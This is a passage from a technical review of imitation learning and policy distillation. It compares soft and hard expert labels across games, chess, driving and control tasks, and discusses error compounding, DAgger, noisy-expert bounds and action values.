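The soft-label student scored highest in every game, by between 2 and 17 percentage points. But the chosen-action student also outscored the expert in Freeway and Q*bert. In Q*bert it beat the expert by 48%, compared with 55% for the soft-label student, so most of the improvement there came from something the two kinds of training share. Rusu and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that distillation acts as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting accidental details. Even students with a quarter of the expert's parameters averaged 108% of its score across ten games, though those students were trained only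 on soft labels.

They also suggest why chosen-action labels did worse. Training on them treats a single action as correct in each state. When the expert isn't optimal, this may amplify the noise left over from the expert's learning.

Suppose the Q-values for moving left and right are 5.001 and 5.000 in one frame, and a small error in the network reverses them in the next. The chosen-action label flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The soft label at a temperature of 0.01 moves only from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.001, the soft label would give the better action a probability of 0.993.

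The squared-error student did worst even though its labels held the most information. In the same example, a student that swaps the two Q-values picks the wrong action but adds only two millionths to its squared error, while one that overestimates both by 0.5 still picks the right action but adds 0.5. Rusu and colleagues explain the result the same way, noting that in many Atari states the best action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the next best, and squared error gives such small differences little weight.

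One weakness of the comparison between soft and chosen-action labels is that the researchers picked the temperature from four candidates (1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) using the same four games on which they compared the labels. The lowest temperature makes a soft label almost the same as a chosen-action label, so the best of the four would probably have matched or beaten the chosen-action student even if softness didn't help. The published scores also lack a measure of spread. Four wins out of four would happen by luck one time in 16, and the two-point lead in Freeway could easily be noise, though the 17-point lead in Breakout is harder to dismiss.

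A follow-up experiment trained one student to play Freeway, Pong and Q*bert, with a separate expert for each game. The student averaged 105.1% of the experts' scores when trained on their chosen actions and 116.9% when trained on soft labels. This supports the first result but isn't independent of it, because both experiments used these games and the same temperature. In Freeway, training on chosen actions did slightly better, by 102.7% to 102.0%.

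The very low temperature suits Q-values, which often need sharpening, but it does not suit soft labels in general. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019) used Atari experts that produced action probabilities directly, and trained students on these without sharpening. Students with a quarter of the expert's parameters reached 94% of its score. Green and colleagues trained no student on the expert's chosen actions, so their result helps in choosing a temperature but not in choosing between hard and soft labels.

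### Hex: equal accuracy, unequal strength

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) has the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of label. It used the board game Hex, played on a nine-by-nine grid of hexagons. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search. For each move, it simulated 10,000 games from the current position, tried the moves that had gone well more often, and then played the move it had tried most.

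The chosen-action label was that most-visited move. The soft label was each move's share of the visits,

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

where n(s, a) is the number of simulations that began with move a and n(s) is the total, here 10,000. The visit counts are already proportions, so this label needs no softmax and the researchers had no temperature to tune. They trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions, one with each kind of label.

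The chosen-action student failed to predict the expert's move 47.0% of the time and the soft-label student 47.7%, but the soft-label student was stronger by 50 Elo points, with an uncertainty of 13. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 50-point lead means scoring about 57% against the weaker player.

A less accurate student can be the stronger player, because accuracy counts every disagreement with the expert equally, while some disagreements hurt the student's chance of winning much more than others. Suppose one student disagrees with the expert in 47 of 100 positions and loses an average of three points of winning chance each time. Another disagrees in 48 positions but loses an average of only two points. The second student is slightly less accurate, but it loses 0.96 points per move instead of 1.41. Training on visit counts favors students like the second, because the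 search divides its visits between moves of similar strength, so the training penalty for confusing those moves is small.

Anthony and colleagues offer this explanation without measuring how serious each student's mistakes were. Lower noise in the visit shares may also have contributed. The search finishes its simulated games with random moves, so a second run could easily reverse the order of two nearly equal top moves. That would change the chosen-action label but barely affect the visit shares.

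The researchers did rule out the low-temperature effect that helped the chess models trained on amateur games. Networks trained on the two kinds of label can differ in confidence, so they had both networks always play their most probable move.

Adding more data helped more than softening the labels. The soft-label student gained 120 Elo points from training on another 300,000 positions, which it reached in its own play and the search then labelled. The final student won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which is too close to half to show that either was better. The student used one pass through a network for each move, while the search ran 10,000 simulations.

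### Visit counts as AlphaZero's training target

Anthony and colleagues wanted a student mainly so that it could guide the next search. Their improved search gives each move a bonus of

$$100\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

where π̂ is the student's probability for the move. The bonus fades as the search visits the move and gathers its own evidence. A student that gives almost no probability to a good second move is a poor guide, because the search may take a long time to try it. Here the order of the other moves matters even if the student never plays them. With the soft-label student as a guide, the search won 97% of its games against the original version.

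AlphaZero works in the same cycle, with the search's visit counts as the network's next labels. The general form of the label includes a temperature τ:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 this is simply each move's share of the visits, as in Hex.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's method, describes a network that learns from two versions of the same label at once. One output learns the ordinary label, and another learns a version softened at a temperature of 4. Learning the softened label is an auxiliary task, one of several the team includes to speed up training and improve the final network.

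Visit counts are an imperfect guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search, because they record how often the search explored each move, and that depends partly on the probabilities the network gave the moves beforehand. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call them a noisy proxy for the best move. They took a released Leela network, which plays at master level without search, and trained it further by self-play with a reward for winning. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

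In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was its second choice. Further training corrected such near misses but recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 0.05. The results of Miłosz and colleagues thus show how the lower-ranked moves in a soft label can be useful. These moves don't immediately help a greedy student, but later training can make them its first choice.

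Accuracy and playing strength also diverged more in this experiment than in Hex. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in play, so it would be expected to score only about 18% against an opponent of its former strength.

### Chess: predicting values or predicting moves

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, found a much larger gap, but their experiment varied more than the type of label. Their expert, the chess engine Stockfish 16, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in millions of positions from human games.

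The researchers trained three small transformers. One predicted the value of a given move in a given position, another predicted the value of a position, and the third cloned Stockfish's best move. The two value-predicting students chose a move by evaluating every legal option and taking the best. The ratings below are relative to the move-cloning student, first with all students trained on the same games and then with all trained on the same number of examples.

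| What the student predicts | Puzzles solved | Matches Stockfish's best move | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The same games gave the move-value student about 30 times as many examples as the cloning student, because each legal move counted as a separate example. The extra data accounts for roughly half its lead. With 40 million examples each, the move-value student was still 252 rating points ahead, which corresponds to a score of about 81% against the cloning student.

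That remaining lead doesn't show how soft labels compare with hard ones, because the move-value student never learns a distribution over moves. It also runs its network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, while the cloning student runs its network only once. The equally strong position-value student effectively looks one move ahead, because it evaluates the boards its moves would lead to.

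Isolating the effect of the label would require training a move-predicting student on Stockfish's values for all the moves, converted into probabilities. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this would close most of the gap, but they didn't test it. One reason to agree with them is that they broke ties between the best moves arbitrarily, so two nearly identical positions could have different chosen-action labels for no chess reason.

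Value labels also lose information in the same positions, because the researchers gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore looked equally good. The value-predicting student sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, and the researchers had to use Stockfish to break the tie. A softmax of these values would have the same flaw, because it gives equal scores equal probabilities.

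The chess result seems to contradict the Atari one, where students that predicted values did worst. Squared error can't fully explain the difference, because a chess student trained with it still solved 80.8% of the puzzles. The quality and spread of the scores probably matter more. Chess values come from a strong engine and lie between 0% and 100%, and one bad move can change them by tens of percentage points. Atari Q-values have no fixed range and contain errors from the expert's own training. The Atari expert also makes 15 decisions a second, so a single action often changes the expected reward very little.

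None of the students outperformed Stockfish. In a tournament, the largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the labels reached 2711.

### Driving: a gain on one set of roads

In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), Zhang, Liniger and colleagues tested soft labels on continuous actions, which can't be listed as separate options. Their expert learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by trial and error. It received an accurate bird's-eye map of the road and traffic, while the student had to drive from a camera image.

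For steering and for acceleration, the expert outputs a beta distribution, a curve over a fixed range whose two parameters set its peak and width. The hard-label student learned to match only the peak, while the soft-label student learned to match the whole curve by minimising the KL divergence. With parameters of 2 and 2, for example, the curve peaks in the middle of the range and has a standard deviation of 22% of the range. With parameters of 20 and 20, the peak is in the same place but the standard deviation is 8%. A student trained only on the peak can't learn whether the expert gives high probability to a wide range of steering angles or only a narrow one.

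The table gives the percentage of routes that each student completed without colliding or getting stuck. NoCrash has simple one-lane roads, while LeaderBoard has longer routes with freeways, roundabouts and lane changes.

| Test conditions | NoCrash, hard | NoCrash, soft | LeaderBoard, hard | LeaderBoard, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training towns and weather | 89 | 91 | 51 | 44 |
| Training towns, new weather | 75 | 73 | 55 | 50 |
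| New towns, training weather | 73 | 84 | 58 | 44 |
| New towns and weather | 57 | 74 | 40 | 39 |

On NoCrash, soft labels helped in the new town and made little difference in the familiar one. In the hardest condition, they also cut the rate of running red lights from 1.4 to 0.68 per kilometre. On LeaderBoard, the soft-label student did worse in all four conditions. The LeaderBoard figures come from a single evaluation run, so the gaps of one and five points are weak evidence that soft labels hurt, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

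The NoCrash gain has other possible causes. The researchers loaded the expert's weights into the final layers of the soft-label student before training, but not into those of the hard-label student. They also changed the loss from the absolute difference between two actions to a divergence between two curves. A fairer test would start both students from random weights, or train the soft-label student on curves with the right peak but a fixed width.

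Changing the expert improved the student more than changing the label did. With hard labels from CARLA's rule-based Autopilot, the student completed 31% of routes in the hardest NoCrash condition. With hard labels from the trained expert it completed 57%, and soft labels raised this to 74%. The two experts had similar success rates in that condition, at 91% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their students to the experts' driving styles. The Autopilot brakes only in emergencies, and its student often stopped for puddles that the simulator had drawn wrongly.

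### Optimisation software: a win for hard labels that proves little

Many planning problems require some of the answers to be whole numbers. A solver first ignores that requirement, then picks a variable with a fractional value, say 3.6 trucks, and splits the problem into one case with at most three trucks and another with at least four. Choosing the variable is called branching, and a good choice can save a lot of work because each case may need to be split again.

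The usual expert is a rule called strong branching, which solves two trial problems for every candidate variable and scores each candidate by how much branching on it would help. It consistently produces small search trees but is far too slow to use at every step. Researchers have therefore trained students to imitate it using its scores, its ranking of the candidates, or only its top choice.

Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their student on the expert's top choice. They argue that this choice is easier to predict than scores or rankings, and that the method also works with experts that don't produce scores. Their student improved on earlier students trained on scores and rankings. On large problems it also beat the hand-designed branching rules of SCIP, a widely used solver.

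The label may have had little to do with this, because Gasse and colleagues also replaced hand-made descriptions of each variable with a graph network that receives the problem's structure directly. Tuning also matters. *ML4CO* (2021) used the same type of network, still trained on the expert's chosen actions, and credits its strong results to careful tuning and suitable training data.

*Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch* (2020) took its soft labels from a different source, a graph network that had already learned to branch. It trained smaller networks, which need less computation, on the graph network's output probabilities. These probabilities are estimates of which variable to choose, so they needn't reflect how far apart the strong-branching scores were.

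A student can beat the expert at branching by solving problems sooner, even if it makes worse choices. The expert, strong branching, makes excellent choices but slowly, so the student can gain time by deciding faster. This kind of gain doesn't require averaging out the expert's errors.

### Soft labels in a radio network

Some recent control work uses soft labels without testing hard ones. In *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025) train a program that picks one of 28 transmission settings for each packet of mobile data. A cautious setting wastes capacity, and an ambitious one risks losing the packet. The expert is a Q-network with about 105,000 parameters, which is too large for older base stations. The students learn from a softmax of its Q-values, as in the Atari experiments.

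The smallest student, with about 3,500 parameters, achieved a data rate within 1% of the expert's in three simulated environments. A network of the same size that learned by trial and error fell short by 10% to 25%. This is good evidence for imitating a large expert instead of training a small network directly. Khosravi and colleagues trained no student on the expert's chosen settings, however, so it is unclear whether those would have worked just as well.

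### The comparisons side by side

Among these tasks, students clearly outscored their experts only in some Atari games, and the kind of label rarely determined whether they did. The final Hex student matched its expert, while the chess and driving students performed worse than theirs. The power-grid result is unusual by comparison, because only the soft-label students clearly outscored their expert.

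The Hex experiment is the best evidence that soft labels can produce a stronger student when almost nothing else changes, but the gain was modest. In the table, a positive result means that soft labels or scores did better than chosen actions.

| Task | Study | Source of the soft label or scores | Result against chosen actions | What else differed or was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Rusu and colleagues | Q-values at a temperature of 0.01 | +2 to +17 points, as a share of the expert's score | Temperature picked on the same games; no spread given |
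| Hex | Anthony and colleagues | Visit counts from a search | +50 Elo | Little; one game and one expert |
| Chess | Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's value for each move | +252 Elo with equal numbers of examples | Student predicts values, not move probabilities, and evaluates every legal move |
| Driving, NoCrash | Zhang and colleagues | Expert's steering and acceleration curves | −2 to +17 points of routes completed | Soft-label student started with some of the expert's weights; different loss |
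| Driving, LeaderBoard | Zhang and colleagues | The same curves | −1 to −14 points of routes completed | The same differences; one evaluation run |
| Solver branching | Gasse and colleagues | Strong-branching scores or rankings | Chosen actions did better | Different network and inputs |
| Power grid | Hassouna and colleagues | Simulated line loads | +3.2 to +5.6 points of competition score | Unknown variation between training runs |

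## How do the expert's errors grow over a long task?

In a long task, one mistake can lead to more, because it can take the student to states that are missing from the expert's records. Language-model researchers call this distribution shift exposure bias. The first mistake can be the student's own error in copying the expert, or an expert error that the student copied correctly.

### Why one wrong turn can cost the whole walk

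Suppose the walk has 100 corners and the student earns a point for each corner it passes on the short route. The walker never leaves that route, so the records cover no other streets. At each corner the student takes a wrong turn with probability 0.001, and after a wrong turn it never finds its way back. It loses an average of 4.9 points per walk. On a walk with 200 corners it loses 18.8, nearly four times as many, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and each wrong turn loses about twice as many points on average. A student that always returned to the route at the next corner would lose only 0.1 points on the shorter walk and 0.2 on the longer one.

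Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical bound on the damage. If the student disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, and each decision earns between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon$$

For the walker, the bound is 10 points for 100 corners and 40 for 200. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no better bound of this form holds in general.

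The expert doesn't have to be good, because J(π*) is the expert's actual performance, good or bad, and ε counts every departure from the expert, even those that would have been improvements.

### DAgger: labels for the states the student reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
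2. Let the student perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new student on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the student that does best in validation.

In step 2 the expert can make some of the decisions, which keeps a weak early student from reaching states that a better one would never see. The expert's share must shrink towards zero over the rounds. In practice, letting the student make every decision after the first round often worked best.

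If a student has an error rate of ε in its own states, its loss satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le uH\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes every decision afterwards. The proof replaces the student with the expert one decision at a time, starting from the end of the run. Each replacement matters only if the two disagree at that decision, and then it changes the total by at most u. If a wrong turn costs the walker two points before the walker is back on the route, u is 2, and the bound for 100 corners at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.2 points. For DAgger itself the bound gains a small constant, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to uH.

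The bound is no better than the quadratic one when nobody can undo a mistake. A switching action that blacks out the grid adds loss at every remaining step, even with the expert back in charge, so u can be as large as H. DAgger also doesn't improve the expert's judgement, so the short-sighted grid expert would label the student's states with the same short-sighted choices.

### When plain cloning is enough

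The quadratic bound was long the standard argument against behaviour cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the usual log loss does much better under certain conditions. Suppose training picks the student from a finite set Π of candidate policies, the expert is one of them, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. After n recorded runs,

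$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and doesn't include the horizon H explicitly. With a million candidates, a pass-or-fail reward (R = 1) and δ = 0.01, 10,000 runs guarantee a loss of at most 0.015, whether a run has ten decisions or ten thousand. If every decision can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H.

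The proof uses whole runs instead of single decisions. Until the student first departs from the expert, both are in the same states. The chance p that the student departs somewhere in its own run therefore equals the chance that it would depart somewhere along the expert's run. The student can lose at most R in a run where it departs, so its average loss is at most Rp. p depends on the number of recorded runs, not their length. A few hundred recorded runs will probably expose a candidate that departs from the expert in one run out of 100, wherever in the run it departs.

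The two bounds give nearly the same result for the walker. With an error rate of 0.001 per corner, p is about 0.095 over 100 corners, so Rp is 9.5 points, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound. As the walk gets longer, the quadratic bound keeps the error rate per corner fixed, while Foster and colleagues keep the number of recorded walks fixed, so the student has more corners to learn from.

They tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that tasks of different lengths were comparable. The gap between student and expert stayed level or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. They also proved that, under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on the bound in general, even if each mistake loses at most one point.

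But this result requires the student to use the same parameters at every decision, as almost all networks do. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with H. The quadratic growth then returns when every decision earns reward, and DAgger can help again. If the expert varies its actions, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

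The requirement most likely to fail in practice is that the expert be among the candidates. A student that drives from a camera image can't reproduce an expert that sees an exact map of the traffic. De Jong and colleagues' grid students lacked forecasts that their experts had.

### Slips that spoil the rest of the run

These bounds compare the student with the expert that supplied its data. If that expert is noisy, the aim may instead be to match how well the expert would do without its slips. The two targets differ greatly on a long task, because an expert that slips in 5% of its decisions gets through 100 decisions without a slip only about six times in 1,000.

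Sriraman and colleagues work out what this costs, using the noisy-expert mixture with slip rate η. They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance D between their whole runs, which is 0 if the runs have the same distribution and 1 if the two policies never produce the same run. If recorded runs are the only data, then up to a constant factor,

$$D(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ (1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,D(\pi^*_\eta,\hat\pi_\eta)$$

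On the right, D is the distance between the noisy expert and a copy of the student with the same noise added, which training can make small. On the left, D is the distance between the clean expert and the student itself, which is the one that matters. κ limits how much more likely an action is under the noise than under the clean policies, and it equals 1 if those policies are deterministic.

Leaving out the constants, (1 − η)^−(H+2) is the factor by which the error can grow, and so the factor by which the number of runs has to grow to make up for it:

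| Slip rate | 10 decisions | 31 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 5.4 | 190 |
| 20% | 15 | 1,600 | 7.7 billion |

Slips cost little while η is well below 1/H. Beyond that, the cost grows exponentially with the horizon.

In the worst case, no method that uses only recorded runs can avoid this growth, even if it is given the exact slip rate and noise distribution. The proof uses something like a corridor of H rooms. In each room, one action leads to the next room and any other leads into an inescapable trap. Two candidate experts act identically until the last room, where they choose different actions, and any slip before that room leads into the trap.

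One run of the clean expert would be enough to identify the correct candidate. But with η = 0.2 and H = 31, the noisy expert reaches the last room only about once in 800 runs, and the runs that end in the trap don't help distinguish the candidates.

In most tasks, a slip does less harm than in the corridor. A walker who slips and turns back still produces plenty of records from late in the walk, so the late corners get labelled.

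### Letting the student lead

The expert's noise does much less damage if the student performs the task and the expert only labels the states. A mistake by the expert then makes one label wrong but doesn't change the rest of the run. In the corridor, a student that takes the right action in each room always reaches the last room, where the expert's label is right 90% of the time when η = 0.2.

In general, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) becomes (1 − η)^−2 when D on the right-hand side of the bound compares labels in the states the student reaches. For η = 0.2, the new factor is about 1.6 at any horizon H. If the clean expert varies its actions and κ is unbounded, the noise can hide rare but deliberate choices. The bound then grows with the square root of H, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

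Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL (noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning):

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Perform the task once with the weighted mixture of the candidates.
3. Ask the noisy expert for one action in each state that this run reached.
4. For each candidate, work out how probable those answers would be if the candidate were the clean expert and the known noise were added. Multiply its weight by that probability raised to the power 1/H.
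5. Repeat for n rounds, then return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

In the corridor, both candidates reach the last room, so every round produces one useful label. The right candidate gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the wrong candidate gives it 0.1. Once these probabilities are raised to the power of 1/31, each correct label shifts the odds towards the right candidate by about 7%, and each wrong label shifts them back by the same amount. The odds should reach 100 to 1 after about 80 rounds. The noisy expert would probably never have reached the last room in 80 recorded runs.

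NAIL's guarantee needs a number of rounds that grows with H². The best lower bound grows only with H, so a better method may exist. NAIL also requires the noise to be known and a weight to be kept for every candidate policy, which is impossible with neural networks. A variant called NAILGUN performs the task by taking the mixture's most probable action in each state. It works with unknown noise if the clean expert is deterministic and the slips are spread widely enough for this choice to recover the clean action. Its guarantee doesn't depend on H.

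### Standard on-policy distillation failed too

In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues replaced the weights with ordinary gradient training of one network. The student takes its most probable action at each step, while the loss compares its full probabilities with the expert's answers. Standard on-policy distillation differs only in that the student samples its actions. They tried both methods with forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL puts the student's distribution first, so it penalises the student mainly for giving probability to actions to which the expert gives low probability.

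One task was to add 31 numbers from 0 to 6, writing down each running total modulo 7. At each total, the noisy expert had a 20% chance of writing a random digit. After its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its runs, or roughly 9,000 of the 3 million in the training data, had no error.

The other task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The expert was a Gemma 3 language model with a billion parameters, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version that solved 9% of the problems before training. The "clean" expert was the larger model sampled at a temperature of 1, and the noisy expert was the same model sampled at a temperature of 4. The clean expert solved 60% of the problems, while the noisy one solved none and often produced strings of random characters.

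| Method | Who performs the task | Addition, clean expert | Addition, noisy expert | GSM8K, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | Learned fastest | Failed | Ended below the untrained student |
| On-policy distillation | The student, sampling | Forward KL stayed near chance; reverse KL learned | Failed | Failed |
| Practical NAIL | The student, greedily | Perfect | Perfect | Beat the untrained student |

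For the last cell, Sriraman and colleagues credit only the reverse-KL version in the main text but both versions in the appendix. With the clean expert on GSM8K, every method that used the student's own runs did much better than cloning, and the two forward-KL versions reached about 40%.

On-policy distillation surprisingly failed at addition, even though it queries the expert in the student's own states. The expert's labels become random after any wrong total, including one the student wrote. A student that matched the noisy expert perfectly would give the right digit a probability of about 83%. If it samples its digits, it gets all 31 totals right only 0.3% of the time, just as the expert does, and most of the labels it collects are useless because they follow an error. A greedy student always writes the most probable digit, so once it has learned the first total, it gets useful labels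 for the second, and so on.

Further runs support this explanation. With the noisy expert, a little randomness in the student's runs was tolerable, but the reverse-KL version got worse at higher temperatures. Mixing the two KL losses in any proportion still gave perfect accuracy, so the direction of the divergence can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

The noise in the addition task is deliberately harsh, since few real experts start answering at random once a student has made a mistake. The noise in GSM8K is artificial in another way, because anyone with the expert's full probabilities could undo the higher temperature exactly by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. The GSM8K experiment is therefore a better guide to experts whose errors nobody can undo.

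### When the student can't copy the expert exactly

The argument for cloning assumes that the student can copy the expert exactly in most runs. This assumption fails for continuous actions, such as steering angles and robot arm movements, because the student is always slightly off. The result then depends on whether small deviations fade or grow. An error of a tenth of a millimetre that grows by 10% per step exceeds a metre after 100 steps.

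*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that a student's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert would smoothly correct any deviation. A student can be nearly perfect on the expert's path and still react wrongly just beside it, and each wrong reaction pushes it further from the path.

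One way to limit this growth is action chunking, in which the student plans several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This stops the student from reacting badly to its own small errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that fairly short chunks are enough to prevent exponential error growth if the system is open-loop stable, meaning that deviations fade by themselves while a fixed plan is carried out. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but planning a long chunk and executing only its first action didn't have the same effect. Chunking badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that isn't stable without feedback.

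Real tasks seem to meet the stability condition only rarely. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured error growth in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by nudging one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replaying the remaining actions unchanged, and tracking how far the new run drifted from the original. Goyal counted a state as stable only if the gap clearly halved over the period, and as unstable only if it clearly doubled.

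Depending on the task, 0% to 5.5% of states in the demonstrations were stable over 24 steps, 3% to 31% were unstable, and the rest showed no clear change. Over the first eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. Errors therefore tended to grow quickly and then level off, which is bad for precise work but much milder than exponential growth over a whole task.

Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the error from clearly growing but seldom made it shrink. Goyal concludes that recovery needs explicit training. Each test measured the effect of a single nudge, so the results don't show how repeated errors add up or how often the robot would fail its task.

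Noise injection can supply that training. Random noise disturbs the expert's actions as it performs the task, and researchers record the actions the expert intended, not the disturbed ones. The data then show how the expert gets back on course. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs removes the exponential growth in error, provided the expert and the system respond smoothly to small changes. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data at once, without seeing the student act. When they used the disturbed actions as labels instead, strong noise made the student perform very badly.

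An expert's mistake can therefore help or hurt the student, depending on what is recorded as the label. The noise in Sriraman and colleagues' expert corrupts both the label and the trajectory, whereas noise injection disturbs the trajectory but leaves the label intact. Even in the addition task, cloning sometimes did slightly better with a little expert noise than with none, which they attribute to the student seeing more varied states.

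Some engineers prefer a single round of correction to DAgger's many. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) trained students to defend a goal in simulated air hockey, where the puck disappears from view for up to half a second. They began with 20,000 episodes played by the expert. Early students then played another 20,000, and the expert labelled every step. Fan and Obst then trained new students from scratch on both sets.

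This expert relies on memory, so it had to follow each student's episode from the start before it could provide the action it would have taken. The best students saved about as many shots as the expert did. All the final students had the correction round, so comparing them doesn't show how much that round contributed.

### What soft labels do about distribution shift

Soft labels give the student more information about the actions in each state, but they don't add new states to the training data. They can lower the student's error rate on the expert's path by reducing noise in training. For the walker's student, halving the error rate to 0.0005 would cut the loss over 100 corners from 4.9 points to 2.5. Over 200 corners the loss would still be 9.7 points, because it grows with the horizon as before.

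In the three-action grid example, the expert never takes the second rewiring, so its runs may contain no examples of what to do afterwards. A student that samples from the label takes a different action from the expert 27% of the time. Over ten such decisions in a row, it would match the expert on all ten only about 4% of the time. Soft labels can therefore make distribution shift worse for a student that samples. A greedy student mostly avoids this, though it still departs from the expert's choice wherever it ranks a different action first.

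Soft labels also don't make up for runs that the expert's mistakes cut short. In the last room of the corridor, a soft label would identify the right action on the first visit, while a student using sampled labels might need several visits to be sure of it. But the noisy expert would still take about 800 runs to reach that room.

An experiment on the addition task shows the same thing. The forward-KL version of NAIL trained on hard labels, each a single sampled action, and reached perfect accuracy with the noisy expert. Reverse-KL on-policy distillation used the expert's actual probabilities for the actions the student sampled, and learned nothing. In Hex, too, having the expert label positions from the student's own play helped more than softening the labels, though some of that gain must come from having four times as much data.

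## Can scores that count later consequences take the student past the expert?

A student that learns from an expert's action values can outperform the expert, even if the student fits every label perfectly. An action value is the expected total reward from taking an action now and then following a given policy, here the expert's.

Most of the labels discussed so far record how likely the expert is to choose each action or, on the grid, how good each action is five minutes ahead, so softening them can't reveal harm that arrives an hour later.

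### A rewiring that costs more later

Suppose a run on the grid has two decisions an hour apart, and the reward for each is the busiest line's spare capacity. Two rewirings are feasible at the first decision. They leave the busiest line at 88% and 89% of capacity, so their rewards are 0.12 and 0.11. Then demand rises. The best available action now leaves the busiest line at 99% after the first rewiring and 90% after the second. The soft labels in the table use a temperature of 0.01.

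| First action | Reward now | Reward an hour later | Action value | Soft label from reward now | Soft label from action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% load | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.731 | 0.0003 |
| 89% load | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.269 | 0.9997 |

The short-sighted expert takes the first rewiring and earns 0.13 in total. A student that takes the action with the highest value earns 0.21. This works even if the expert never realises that its choice was wrong, because it only has to finish the run after an action it wouldn't have taken itself.

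Action values give a student no advantage over an expert that already acts on them. Rusu and colleagues' Atari expert chose its actions this way, so its students' gains need a different explanation.

### Why the student does at least as well

Write Qᵉ(s, a) for the expert's action value and Vᵉ(s) for the total reward the expert expects from state s when it makes the current decision too. The performance difference lemma then compares any student π with the expert πᵉ:

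$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^e)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,Q^e_t(s_t,a_t)-V^e_t(s_t)\,\big]$$

The expectation averages over the states and actions in the student's own runs. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002).

The proof swaps one policy for the other, one decision at a time, as in the proof of DAgger's bound. At each swap, the student makes all earlier decisions and the expert makes all later ones. Each swap changes the expected total by exactly the term in brackets, and these changes add up to the whole difference.

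Vᵉ is the average of Qᵉ over the expert's choices, so it can't exceed the highest Qᵉ in that state. If the student always takes the action with the highest Qᵉ, no term in the sum is negative, and the student does at least as well as the expert. It does better if it reaches a state where some action has a higher value than the expert's choice. In the grid example, the term is 0.21 − 0.13 = 0.08 at the first decision. It is zero at the second, because nothing follows and even a short-sighted expert chooses correctly, so the student's total gain is 0.08.

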